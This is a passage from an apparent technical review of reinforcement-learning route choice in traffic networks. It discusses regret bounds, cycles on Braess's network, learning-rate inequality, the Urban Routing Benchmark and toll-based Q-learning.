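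After day 5 in the table, the driver would assign the narrow road times of 22, 21.2, 20.8, 20.8 and 20.8 minutes, an average of 21.12. The wide road's average is 20, so the narrow road's estimated regret is 1.12 minutes. The narrow road's true average over the five days is also 20, so its true regret is zero. The driver uses the estimated regret in place of the reward in the Q-learning update, and then favours the route with the lowest value.

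Exploration shrinks over time. On day *t* each driver chooses at random with probability μ^*t*, where μ is slightly below 1. For *K* routes and *T* days, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Ramos and colleagues bound expected regret by a quantity of the order of

φ = (*K* − 1)/(*KT*) · (μ + μ² + … + μ^*T*).

They then argue that traffic converges to a state in which no driver can gain more than φ on average by changing route. They describe this as the first proof that reinforcement learning agents reach an approximate user equilibrium in route choice without further assumptions.

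They tested the algorithm with 4,200 drivers on Braess's network and two larger versions of it, in 30 runs of 10,000 rounds each.

| Routes | Bound on regret | Regret, new algorithm | Regret, plain Q-learning | Match with equilibrium travel time, new algorithm | Match, plain Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0066 | 0.0006 | 0.0077 | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 0.0159 | 0.0009 | 0.0191 | 99.9% | 92.6% |
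| 7 | 0.0342 | 0.0003 | 0.0078 | 99.5% | 91.7% |

The experiments are more convincing than the proof. The formula for φ gives the average probability that a driver randomly picks a route other than its favourite, so it limits regret only if the favourite is the best route. To show that it is, the proof relies on drivers trying every route infinitely often. But with μ = 0.99, the exploration probabilities add up to only 99, so each driver makes about 99 random choices, or 33 per route on Braess's network, however long the simulation runs. Ramos and colleagues calculate that a driver needs about 738 trips on a route to estimate its reward to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

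Almost all of the exploration also happens early. After round 1,000, each driver makes on average only 0.004 further random choices. The learning rate shrinks in the same way, so the drivers' estimates nearly stop changing too. The drivers may have stopped near equilibrium because the early rounds gave them good enough estimates on these networks. If so, the same result isn't guaranteed on other networks.

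In *Regret Minimisation and System-Efficiency in Route Choice*, Ramos, Bazzan and da Silva report that the method also did well on more realistic road networks, with an average match with equilibrium of 99.994 per cent. In *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024), Dadi and colleagues give a stronger theoretical guarantee for a different algorithm. The number of rounds that algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the desired precision, the number of players and the number of links.

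### Cycles in Braess's network

A poor match with equilibrium doesn't necessarily mean longer trips. In Braess's example with the shortcut, let *u* be the share of drivers on the upper route and *d* the share on the lower one. The upper route then takes 2 − *d*, the lower route 2 − *u* and the shortcut 2 − *u* − *d*. The mean is

2 − *u*(1 − *u*) − *d*(1 − *d*).

At equilibrium, everyone takes the shortcut and the mean travel time is 2. No other split has a higher mean, so learners who miss the equilibrium do at least as well on average. Drivers who chose among the three routes at random would average 1.56, close to the optimum of 1.5.

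Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 Q-learners on this network for 100,000 rounds, with 40 runs for each setting and a fixed exploration rate of ε = 0.01. At that rate, drivers who otherwise always took the shortcut would have an average cost of 1.99. The learners did better because their costs repeatedly fell suddenly from near equilibrium towards the optimum, then climbed gradually back.

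Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to delays in learning, and the formulas above suggest how this works. At equilibrium all three routes take 2, so one slightly faster trip can make the upper or lower route look best. A trip on the upper route never takes more than 2, and it gets faster with every driver who moves to the lower route. As more drivers leave the shortcut, the two old routes become more attractive to the drivers already on them, and the mean travel time falls quickly.

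The climb back takes longer because drivers on the old routes have outdated estimates of the shortcut. Suppose 40 drivers are on each old route and 20 on the shortcut. The old routes take 1.6 and the shortcut 1.2, but a driver who last used the shortcut when it was crowded may still expect 1.95. This driver tries it again only through a random choice, about once in 300 rounds. As drivers rediscover the shortcut one by one, it fills up and all trips get longer.

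The learning rate determines how much a driver learns from such a trial. At α = 0.7, a single trip at 1.2 lowers the estimate from 1.95 to about 1.43, and the driver switches to the shortcut. At α = 0.01, the estimate falls only to 1.94. If traffic stayed the same, the driver would need 63 trials, or almost 19,000 rounds, to switch. In the simulations, slow learners do have much longer cycles, with long flat stretches near equilibrium. Mean cost over the whole run was lowest with learning rates between 0.6 and 0.8, whether the learners started with random estimates or with estimates that put them all on the shortcut.

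The result also occurs with slower learning. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, 100 Q-learners with α = 0.1 did much better than equilibrium on Braess's network. Their update also gave some weight to future rewards.

The epsilon-greedy rule probably contributes to the swings, because a tiny change in an estimate can move a driver entirely from one route to another. Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan study a smooth form of Q-learning instead in *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*. They prove that exploration brings these learners close to an equilibrium in any network game, which is a game between neighbours on a graph and need not involve roads.

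A commuter making one trip a day would take 274 years to complete 100,000 rounds. The simulations are therefore a better model of programs that choose many times a day, such as internet routers, than of commuters.

### Information about other routes

Carissimo and colleagues also gave drivers information about the routes they had not taken. After each round, drivers updated their estimates for these routes with a second learning rate, β, which was no larger than α. At β = 0, drivers learn only from their own trips. At β = α, they learn equally fast about all routes, so no estimate is more outdated than another.

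Higher values of β made the average trip longer, even though each driver gained by using the extra information, whatever the others did. At the highest value, the cycles disappeared and drivers settled at equilibrium, which supports the explanation that outdated estimates cause the cycles. Carissimo and colleagues suggest that a traffic authority could shorten trips by limiting how quickly drivers learn about other routes.

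That advice makes sense on Braess's network, where equilibrium is the worst possible outcome, but not on two identical roads, where equilibrium is also the optimum and drivers with outdated estimates can only do worse.

### Why designers would not choose the best learning rate

The best results came when all 100 drivers used a learning rate of about 0.6. Carissimo and colleagues then asked whether this would last if each driver had its own designer, who wanted only to shorten that driver's trips. They gave one driver a different learning rate and compared its average travel time with the whole group's.

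If the other drivers use a learning rate of 0.6, the best rate for one driver is about 0.01, because the others keep changing routes and a slow learner averages out the resulting noise in travel times. If the others use rates below about 0.05, a fast learner does better, because traffic changes slowly enough to follow. Similarly, when everyone else explores 1 per cent of the time, a driver gains by exploring more. Carissimo and colleagues found no learning rate or exploration rate that every designer would keep if all the others used it.

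A designer could do even better with a program that doesn't learn and always takes the shortcut, because the shortcut is never slower than the other routes. If every designer wrote such a program, everyone would be back at equilibrium, with a travel time of 2. According to Carissimo and colleagues, designers who each choose the best learning rate for themselves end up with a mix of high and low rates, and gain little or nothing over equilibrium.

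### Is this collusion?

Carissimo and colleagues describe the cycles as tacit collusion, a term from research on pricing for when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) shows in simulations that Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices can learn to do this. The more prices the programs can choose from, the more often they settle into Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price sharply.

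The drivers' cycles are similar in shape to those of Klein's programs, and in both cases the players do better than at the equilibrium of a single round. The word "collusion" fits if it means only this. But Klein's programs converge to strategies that produce cycles, whereas the drivers' cycles come from learning that never ends.

The behavior of the Q-learners on Braess's network is better described as "accidental coordination" than as collusion. Colluders usually hold back because they expect rivals to retaliate if they don't. The Q-learners can't do this, since they store only three estimates and do not observe what anyone else chose. A driver who takes the shortcut more often than the others simply has shorter trips. Information about other routes also makes the low travel times disappear, although colluders would normally benefit from watching each other.

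Carissimo and colleagues argue that the designers may be the ones colluding. Since designers acting alone would not choose the settings that produce strong cycles, they write that cycles with high average prices are evidence of collusion. This goes further than their results allow, because designers could all use the same learning rate simply by keeping the default in a popular software package. Carissimo and colleagues also simulated route choice, and they leave open whether Q-learners that never stop exploring would cycle in a pricing game.

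### The price of learning

Carissimo and colleagues study what one driver gains by learning at a different speed from the rest, while Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, study what happens when a whole neighbourhood learns at a different speed. They measure efficiency by the price of learning, the expected total travel time in a given round divided by the total at the system optimum. In the two-road example, it is 1.22 with 700 drivers on the narrow road and 1.07 at equilibrium. Unlike the price of anarchy, this ratio includes time lost because drivers have not finished learning.

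The first test by Michailidis and colleagues uses a Braess network with two origins and 100 agents at each. From each origin, one link leads to junction C and takes *x*/100, where *x* is the number of agents on the link. Another leads to junction D and always takes 1. The link from C to the destination takes 1, and the link from D to the destination, which agents from both origins share, takes *x*/200. A shortcut from C to D takes no time. At equilibrium, all 200 agents use the shortcut and each trip takes 2, compared with 1.5 at the optimum.

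*Understanding Fairness in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2025), an earlier study of the same network, shows how one group can gain an advantage. All agents had a learning rate of 0.01, but the two groups explored at different constant rates.

| Random choices, first origin | Random choices, second origin | Total time relative to optimum | Advantage of the group that explores more |
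|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.251 | – |
| 60% | 60% | 1.122 | – |
| 100% | 100% | 1.039 | – |
| 20% | 100% | 1.133 | 0.104 |

Learning explains almost none of the differences between these rows. If every agent took the shortcut except when choosing at random, the figures would be the same to three decimal places. The agents had learned the equilibrium route, and total time fell only because random choices sent some of them onto other routes.

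The more exploratory group has an advantage because of the shape of the network. Each group has its own link to C, so when its members spread out at random, they relieve congestion mainly for each other. An individual agent still loses time by exploring, because the shortcut is never slower, so the result doesn't mean that a commuter who tries more routes will have shorter trips.

In the 2026 study, all agents explored less and less over 10,000 rounds, and the groups differed in their learning rates instead. The average rate was always 0.2. At the most unequal ratio, five to one, the two groups' rates were about 0.33 and 0.07. When the rates were equal, total time settled between the optimum and equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When they were unequal, total time was similar, but the faster learners had shorter trips throughout. The plots show differences of up to roughly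 0.1, on trips that take between 1.5 and 2.

This seems to contradict Carissimo and colleagues, who found that a slow learner does best among fast ones, but they changed the learning rate of only one driver. A whole group of fast learners may spread out more over the routes, which would again reduce congestion on the link that only they use. A test in which both groups share all their links could show whether learning speed or the network causes the advantage.

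### Three versions of the Amsterdam metro

Michailidis and colleagues also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro, with 200 travellers going to Central station, 100 from the west and 100 from the east. Travel time on a link rises with crowding and doubles if all 200 use it. They compared the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the present network, and one with a hypothetical line from the west to Amstel station.

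| Network | Mean minutes at equilibrium | Extra minutes for travellers from the west |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| With the West–Amstel line as well | 33.2 | 4.5 |

In all three networks, the equilibrium is also the optimum, to the precision Michailidis and colleagues report. Travellers who fail to reach it can therefore only make the average trip longer, whereas on Braess's network they could make it shorter.

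In the first two networks, the price of learning eventually fell to 1.0 at every ratio of learning rates. At ratios of five to one, it stayed well above 1.0 for thousands of rounds, and 2,000 rounds would be about eight years at one round per working day. With the North–South line, travellers from the west also had a larger disadvantage than at equilibrium when those from the east learned faster. With the West–Amstel line, the price of learning stayed above 1.0 until the end at some ratios, so travellers in those cases never got the full benefit of the line.

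Michailidis and colleagues treat learning speed as a sign of wealth and recommend targeted travel information for people who adapt slowly. The research they cite links wealth to exploring more and accepting more risk, which isn't the same as learning faster, and they have no measurements of how quickly real commuters learn. Better information is still a reasonable remedy in their model because it would help travellers reach an efficient equilibrium, but on Braess's network the same policy could make everyone's trip longer.

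### Telling convergence, cycling and incomplete learning apart

Total travel time alone doesn't show what a group of agents has learned. On Braess's network with one origin, a mean cost of 1.75 can arise in at least three ways:

- About 15 per cent of drivers stay on each of the old routes because they have an outdated estimate of the shortcut and no longer explore.
- Traffic spends half of the time at equilibrium and half at the optimum.
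- Every driver has learned to take the shortcut but chooses at random 44 per cent of the time.

A plot of mean travel time in each round would show the cycle. To find the effect of random choices, a researcher can set ε to zero at the end of training and measure travel times again before the agents learn anything new. If the mean rises to 2, the agents had converged to the equilibrium route and only their random choices had kept the mean lower.

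Agents with outdated estimates no longer change routes, but the relative gap shows that they are not at equilibrium. With 15 per cent of agents on each old route, the gap is about 3 per cent. Another test is to tell every agent the current travel time on each route and let learning continue. Agents at equilibrium would have no reason to move, while those that had stopped too early would start switching to the shortcut.

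Whether agents converge depends on how they explore, how quickly they learn and which routes they get information about. Convergence is desirable on some networks but not on others. Q-learners with outdated estimates save time on Braess's network but lose time on the Amsterdam metro, so a low average travel time in one small game is poor evidence that the same learners would do well in another.

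## How do reinforcement learning agents do in simulated cities?

The Q-learners on Braess's network chose among three routes, so each needed only three numbers. A driver crossing a city passes many junctions, and the best road at each one depends on the time and on where the other vehicles are. Researchers therefore replace the list of numbers with a neural network, an adjustable formula that estimates the reward of each action from what the agent observes. Some take one of Wardrop's two states as the target and measure how close the agents come to it. Others place learning vehicles among simulated human drivers and compare travel times, which shows which group is faster but not whether traffic is near either state.

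### A choice at every junction

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games* (2022, first posted in 2020), Shou, Chen and colleagues let vehicles choose a road at each junction instead of a whole route at the start. A Markov game is played in steps, and the next state depends only on the current state and the players' current actions. In the routing version, a vehicle observes its current junction and the time, picks an outgoing road, and receives the negative of the travel time on that road as its reward. The rewards over a trip add up to the negative of its total travel time.

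Since a choice now affects what comes later, the Q-learning update has to include the rest of the trip. The estimate for taking link *a* in state *s* becomes

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α(*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *r* is the reward on the link, *s*′ is the junction and time at which the vehicle leaves it, and the maximum covers all links available there. If a link takes 3 minutes and the best estimate from its far end is −12, the estimate moves towards −15.

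The right estimate also depends on what all the other vehicles do, and with a thousand vehicles there are far too many combinations to learn. Shou and colleagues replace these combinations with one number, the traffic on the chosen link just after the vehicle enters it. They call this number the mean action and the approach a mean-field method. In one of their examples, the travel time on a link is 40 time units multiplied by the number of vehicles on it, so the link's value is −40 for a vehicle alone there and −80 if there are two. To choose a link, a vehicle averages each link's values over the traffic it expects there. Vehicles with the same destination share one neural network, which keeps the number of networks small.

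Shou and colleagues argue that an equilibrium of this game is a dynamic user equilibrium in experienced travel times if the traffic comes from a deterministic network loading model and drivers have perfect information. The loading model then replaces the game's environment, and in equilibrium no vehicle can shorten its trip by changing its choices. Their evidence that the learning algorithm reaches this state comes from numerical tests on three small networks, where they compared the algorithm with a conventional method that repeatedly simulates traffic and moves vehicles to faster routes.

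| Network | Vehicles | Mean trip with both methods (time units) | Computing time, learning | Computing time, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 50 | 13.7 | 1 min 29 s | 11 s |
| Two routes, with spillback | 90 | 26 | 6 min 37 s | 57 s |
| 13 junctions, 24 links | 20 | 5.5 | 2 min 7 s | 19 s |

Equal mean travel times are weak evidence that the two methods split the traffic between routes in the same way. In the first test, the routes take 4 and 2 time units when empty, and each lets two vehicles through per time unit. The conventional method put 20 vehicles on the longer route and 30 on the shorter one. But a simple queue calculation gives the same mean to within 0.1 time units for any number from 20 to 25 on the longer route.

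By the same calculation, a split of 20 and 30 is probably not quite an equilibrium. The thirty vehicles on the shorter route need 15 time units to get through and the twenty on the longer route need 10, so the last driver on the shorter route arrives about three units after the last on the longer one and could probably have saved time by switching. Shou and colleagues considered the conventional method finished when both routes had the same average travel time, but equal averages do not guarantee that every driver is on a fastest route.

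Shou and colleagues ran their largest test on part of upper Manhattan, with 69 junctions and 166 links, in the traffic simulator SUMO. In it, 120 learning vehicles shared the roads with about 2,100 others that did not adapt, and an accident blocked one link from second 180 to second 490. The learners' average trip time fell from more than 900 seconds to about 570 and stayed there. However, the researchers did not calculate an equilibrium or a relative gap for this network.

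The accident happened at the same moment in every episode, so the vehicles could learn when it would end. Near the end, some waited for the road to reopen instead of taking a detour. Drivers with a good forecast would behave this way, but the result is weak evidence of how the vehicles would respond to an accident they had not met in training.

### One agent for each pair of places

Giving each traveller an agent becomes impractical in a large city. In *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment*, each agent instead handles all trips between one origin and one destination, so the Sioux Falls network needs 528 agents for 360,600 travellers. At each step, an agent observes travel times and congestion on up to six routes and decides what share of its travellers to send along each. It draws the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, so they add up to 1. The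 program sets shares below 0.0001 to zero because many routes should carry no traffic in a good solution.

The reward comes from a local relative gap. If an agent has *d* travellers, *h*(*r*) of them on route *r*, and its fastest route takes *m* minutes, the gap is

*g* = Σ *h*(*r*)*c*(*r*) / (*dm*) − 1.

The first reward is −*g*, and each later reward is the amount by which *g* has fallen since the step before. If a single agent routes all 1,000 drivers in the two-road example and starts with 700 on the narrow road, the gap is 14 per cent and the first reward is −0.14. If it then moves 100 drivers to the wide road, the gap falls to 6 per cent and the second reward is 0.08. The two rewards add up to −0.06, and after any number of steps the total is the negative of the current gap. In training, however, each reward counts for three quarters as much as one received a step earlier, so the agents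 also gain by closing the gap quickly.

This reward leads the agent to send 500 drivers down the narrow road, where the gap is zero. An agent rewarded for reducing its travellers' total time would send only 250, which is the system optimum. If every agent's local gap is zero, the gap for the whole network is zero too, so agents that look only at their own trips can still find the user equilibrium.

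The main reported result is for Sioux Falls, where the target was the system optimum rather than user equilibrium. After ten steps, the trained agents reached a gap of 0.0046, about 95 per cent smaller than the Frank–Wolfe method's 0.0923. The only test of user equilibrium used a network with 13 junctions, four origin-destination pairs and 1,700 travellers. The new method reached a gap of 0.02 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent for a version with one agent per traveller.

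The count of ten steps also excludes training. The agents had practised on the same network with varying numbers of travellers, whereas Frank–Wolfe had no such preparation. The agents' route lists were also computed beforehand, using a shortest-path search or conventional assignment methods. Frank–Wolfe can catch up with more steps, because each step brings it closer to the target, while errors in the neural networks eventually stop the agents from improving. On Sioux Falls, the agents' smallest gap within 50 steps was 0.0017. The comparison also omits the faster conventional algorithms that planners have developed since Frank–Wolfe.

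### Models of drivers, or ways to calculate?

This method is best understood as a solver, because its agent divides thousands of commuters among six routes and does not represent any driver. If the relative gap is part of the reward, a small gap shows that training succeeded, not that commuters or independent vehicles would reach equilibrium by themselves. The method could still be useful when someone needs a good answer within a few steps, for example because each step requires a slow traffic simulation.

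The vehicles of Shou and colleagues are closer to a model of drivers, since each minimises its own travel time and keeps its own policy. As a solver, their method is slow on the small networks, taking about seven or eight times as long as the conventional one. It is also unrealistic in some ways as a model of learning, because all vehicles with the same destination learn from each other's trips through the shared network and repeat an identical day hundreds of times. To test it as a model, researchers would have to compare how travel times change during training with how they change when real navigation systems or drivers adapt. Checking only whether training ends at the equilibrium would not be enough, because many different learning rules would end there.

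### Twenty-two drivers and two equilibria

In the two studies above, vehicles or agents with the same destination or origin-destination pair share a policy or a neural network. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) had vehicles learn at the same time in SUMO, on a network with two routes. Twenty-two drivers travel between the same two points each day. One route is shorter, but its traffic must give way to traffic on the longer one.

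This rule creates two equilibria. If everyone takes the short route, there is nobody to give way to, and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long route, the average trip takes 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched to the short route would have to wait for a gap in the traffic from the long one. Beckmann's formulation rules out two equilibria with different travel times only because it assumes that the time on each link depends on that link's traffic alone. Here the delay on the short route also depends on traffic on the long one.

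Psarou and colleagues first let simulated human drivers settle for 200 days at one of the equilibria. When they replaced one driver with a learning vehicle, every algorithm they tried soon learned to take the same route as everyone else. They then replaced ten drivers at once, while the other twelve kept their routes. The ten vehicles observed their departure time and how many earlier drivers had taken each route, and learned for about 8,000 days with one of seven algorithms:

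- Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each vehicle its own neural network to estimate the reward of each route.
- Value decomposition networks (VDN) train the vehicles as a team, by assuming that the value of their joint choice is the sum of their individual estimates.
- QMIX also trains a team, but combines the estimates with a more flexible formula in which a higher individual estimate never lowers the team's.
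- Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) adjusts each vehicle's route probabilities directly and limits how much they can change in one update.
- Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) does the same, but during training it evaluates the vehicles' choices using information about all of them.
- Independent soft actor-critic (ISAC) also rewards a vehicle for keeping its choices varied, and multi-agent soft actor-critic (MASAC) adds shared information during training.

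The table gives the average trip in seconds for all 22 drivers after training.

| Algorithm | Everyone on the short route at first | Everyone on the long route at first |
|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| QMIX | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| VDN | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| IQL | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| MASAC | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| ISAC | 71.8 | 70.6 |

Only IPPO and MAPPO learned to take the short route when the human drivers were already on it. Their average travel times are slightly above 53.1 seconds, which suggests that some runs had not fully settled. With the other five algorithms, vehicles kept choosing each route about half the time. Psarou and colleagues suggest that QMIX and VDN did badly because they are designed for cooperation, and ISAC and MASAC because they combine neural networks with learning from stored experience. Some algorithms had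 trouble even with three to five learning vehicles.

No algorithm in the table moved traffic from the worse equilibrium to the better one. IPPO and MAPPO settled at whichever equilibrium the human drivers had started from. This is the best choice for a selfish vehicle, which would lose time if it alone left the long route. Both outcomes would therefore pass a test against user equilibrium, although the average trip is 24 per cent longer in the worse equilibrium.

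The vehicles also took longer to learn the better equilibrium, needing around 6,000 days to return to the short route but about 1,000 to return to the long one. The priority rule probably explains the difference. A vehicle that tries the long route while the others are on the short one delays them, which makes the short route look worse to the vehicles still learning. In the reverse case, the vehicle trying the short route has to wait but barely delays the others.

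In another version, each human driver also had a 10 per cent chance of switching to the other route. Traffic started at the better equilibrium but moved towards the worse one. The average trip took 70.1 seconds with IPPO and 72.3 seconds with MAPPO, both longer than at the worse equilibrium.

Psarou and colleagues conclude that training on real streets would be too disruptive, since 8,000 days is almost 22 years. They also doubt that simulators are realistic enough to replace it, because real commuters change their plans and have far more routes to choose from. But the number of days depends partly on the training setup. The vehicles updated their policies only once every 40 days, so they made 200 updates in 8,000 days. Ten vehicles with two routes each have 1,024 possible combinations, and a program trying one a day could have tested them all in less than three years.

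One result needs checking. A version of IPPO with centralised training averaged 39.5 seconds from the worse starting point, far below the 53.1 seconds that Psarou and colleagues describe as the system optimum. Either some mixture of routes is better than both equilibria or the figure is wrong.

### The Urban Routing Benchmark

The same research group, COeXISTENCE at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, built tools to run such tests on real street networks. RouteRL sends each day's chosen routes to the traffic simulator SUMO, which returns the travel times that the vehicles learn from. The Urban Routing Benchmark (URB) adds standard tasks, a leaderboard and 29 networks with realistic demand. In the main task, simulated people learn their routes for 200 days. Autonomous vehicles then replace 40 per cent of them and learn to shorten their own trips.

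Akman and colleagues report that after long, resource-intensive training, reinforcement learning algorithms "rarely outperformed humans". The leaderboard in COeXISTENCE's *Urban Routing Benchmark* covers two French towns and the German city of Ingolstadt, with roughly 90 to 420 learning vehicles. The table gives the autonomous vehicles' average trip time in minutes, which for the four learning algorithms is a mean over five runs.

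| How the vehicles chose | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.71 |
| IQL | 3.53 | 3.01 | 4.81 |
| MAPPO | 3.51 | 3.05 | 4.82 |
| QMIX | 3.21 | 3.14 | 4.87 |
| At random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Fastest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Greedy | 3.01 | 2.74 | 4.24 |
| Simulated people (all drivers, before the change) | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |

In Ingolstadt, IPPO was the only learner that did better than choosing at random. Greedy, a centralised baseline that does not use reinforcement learning, was faster than every learner in all three places. The algorithms also ranked differently than in the two-route test. QMIX failed that test but did best of the learners in St. Arnoult, where MAPPO was barely better than chance.

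QMIX beat the simulated people in four of its five runs in St. Arnoult, even though its average of 3.21 minutes is longer than theirs. Its standard deviation of 0.21 minutes would fit four runs at about 3.1 minutes and one at about 3.6, which is as slow as random choice. In Provins and Ingolstadt, QMIX won no runs and had the highest average of the four algorithms.

Even the four wins may be due to which drivers the vehicles replaced. The 3.15 minutes for simulated people is an average over all drivers. Those who were not replaced averaged 3.24 or 3.25 minutes in every test, whether the autonomous vehicles used Greedy or chose at random, so their trips had probably been about that long before. The drivers who were replaced would then have averaged about 3.0 minutes, since 0.6 × 3.24 + 0.4 × 3.01 = 3.15. If so, even QMIX's better runs were slower than the same trips had been when people chose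 the routes.

The two-route experiment shows how large such differences between groups can be. Once IPPO's vehicles had all returned to the long route, they averaged 69.9 seconds and the human drivers 62.5, although everyone took the same route as before. The gap arose because IPPO's vehicles had less favourable places in the departure order. A fair comparison has to use the same trips before and after the change.

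In St. Arnoult and Provins, a vehicle that ignored traffic and always took the route that is fastest on empty roads did about as well as Greedy. This suggests that the best route there depends little on what other vehicles do, and that coordination is not very hard. The learners still failed to find the best route reliably, which seems to be due more to slow or noisy learning than to the conflict between individual and common interests that Wardrop's two principles describe. More congested versions of the same networks would test that conflict better.

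### What a comparison with simulated people shows

URB compares learners with simulated people, routing that assumes empty roads, and random route choice, but not with a calculated user equilibrium or system optimum. The simulated people are meant to be near equilibrium after 200 days of learning, but without a relative gap for their traffic, readers cannot tell how close they are.

When learners do worse than the simulated people they replaced, a better joint choice existed, because the autonomous vehicles have the same departure times and available routes and could have matched those drivers' travel times by copying them. The learners may still be at equilibrium, since on a network like Braess's, selfish vehicles at equilibrium can be slower than people who choose less carefully. That explanation is unlikely in St. Arnoult and Provins. Vehicles that took the route that would be fastest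 on empty roads had much shorter trips there than vehicles trained with most of the algorithms, while the remaining drivers' times were almost the same in both cases. Many individual learners could therefore probably have shortened their trips by switching routes.

An agent's win over simulated people is harder to interpret, because they make mistakes by design. In the earlier logit example with 800 drivers on two roads, the narrow road takes 19 minutes and the average trip takes 19.4. A vehicle that always took the narrow road would be about 2 per cent faster than the average person, just because it never picks the slower road. The size of this advantage depends on how much error the researcher built into the simulated people.

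The same question arises with a newer result in which learners did shorten their trips. In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues reported tests on the Ingolstadt and Provins networks with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a route more likely after it brings a good reward. Each autonomous vehicle learned independently for 10,000 days to shorten its own trip. In Ingolstadt, where 40 per cent of vehicles were autonomous, those vehicles were 3.74 per cent faster than the drivers they had replaced. Other drivers became 1.66 per cent slower, and the average over all vehicles improved by 0.50 per cent.

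This comparison uses the same trips before and after, so it avoids the problem with QMIX's wins. It also shows that independent learners can do better than simulated people on a network where all four URB algorithms had failed. The reason for the improvement is unclear because the new tests used a different algorithm and gave the simulated people 300 days to learn instead of 200.

If the simulated drivers had been at an exact user equilibrium, and no other equilibrium existed, selfish vehicles would, once their route choices settled, have had the same travel times as the drivers they replaced. The 3.74 per cent gain therefore suggests that the starting traffic was some way from equilibrium, as expected from a model in which people choose partly at random. The vehicles may have moved traffic closer to user equilibrium, but could still have been far from it when training ended.

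Researchers could measure how far the simulated traffic is from user equilibrium with a moderate amount of computation. The Ingolstadt test has 1,035 vehicles with four routes each, so simulating every vehicle's three alternatives, one at a time with all other choices fixed, would take 3,105 runs, less than a third of the 10,000 days simulated in training. These runs would give the relative gap for one day's traffic, and repeating them for a few days would average out the random choices of the simulated people. The same check on the traffic before the autonomous vehicles arrive would show how much of their gain came from correcting people's mistakes.

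## Can learning route choosers be brought to the system optimum?

The vehicles in the previous section learned to shorten their own trips, and such learning naturally ends at user equilibrium. A better learning algorithm would not bring them closer to the system optimum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the 4/3 limit on the price of anarchy also covers the average travel time of learners whose regret vanishes, and concludes that closing the gap to the system optimum requires a toll "rather than a better optimiser". Researchers who want learners to reach that optimum have therefore changed what drivers pay, what reward vehicles receive, or how often each driver has to take a slow route.

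### A toll worth five minutes

At the optimum of the two-road example, 250 of the 1,000 drivers use the narrow road, which takes 15 minutes, while the wide road takes 20. Each driver on the narrow road adds a total of five minutes to the other drivers' trips. Suppose the road authority charges a toll there that drivers dislike as much as five minutes of travel. Drivers then find the narrow road with its toll as bad as the 20-minute trip on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching and the optimum is also an equilibrium. The toll works without drivers having to follow instructions, provided they can't avoid paying it.

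The toll alone does not make drivers better off. Each driver's travel time and toll add up to the equivalent of 20 minutes, the same as at the equilibrium without a toll. Together, drivers save 1,250 minutes of travel time each morning but pay tolls of equal value, so they gain only if the authority returns the money or spends it on something they want.

The authority could keep the toll at five minutes, or it could charge *x*/50 minutes each day, where *x* is that day's number of drivers on the narrow road. Both tolls have the same equilibrium, but with the daily toll, the narrow road's travel time plus toll rises twice as fast with traffic, which can keep learners from settling. Suppose drivers use Hedge with a learning rate of 0.3 per minute, which settled at equilibrium without a toll, and 300 of them take the narrow road on the first day. With the fixed toll, 241 take it on the second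 day and 251 on the third. With the daily toll, 190 take it on the second day and 325 on the third, and the swings keep growing. The fixed toll avoids these swings, but the authority has to know the optimum in advance to set it.

A program can also search for the right tolls. In *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019), an "incentive designer" changes the rewards of simulated agents travelling through a small network and observes which routes they settle on. It found tolls that led selfish agents to the most efficient flows.

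### Toll-based Q-learning

Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, let each driver calculate its own toll after the trip. Their method requires link cost functions of the form *t*(*x*) = *F* + *px*^*k*, where *F* is the time on the empty link. The marginal-cost toll is then

*x* *t*′(*x*) = *kpx*^*k* = *k*(*t* − *F*).

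To calculate the toll, a driver therefore needs only the trip's actual travel time, its travel time on empty roads, and the exponent *k*. On the narrow road *k* is 1, so a driver whose trip took 15 minutes instead of the empty-road 10 owes a toll of 5 minutes. With the BPR function *k* is 4, so a driver who took 15 minutes on a link that takes 12 when empty owes 12 minutes. Each driver is a Q-learner whose reward is the negative of travel time plus toll.

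The formula estimates the delay a driver causes from the driver's own delay, which fails when the two differ. In Vickrey's queue, the first driver hardly waits but holds up everyone behind, so the formula would charge that driver too little. It would charge the last driver to join too much, because that driver may wait longest but delays nobody.

Ramos and colleagues state a theorem that their learners converge to user equilibrium, which the toll aligns with the system optimum. The proof has the same gap as the proof for the 2017 regret-based learners, because exploration again shrinks too fast. At the rate used for Sioux Falls, each driver makes about 1,000 random choices in total, or about 80 for each of the 12 routes.

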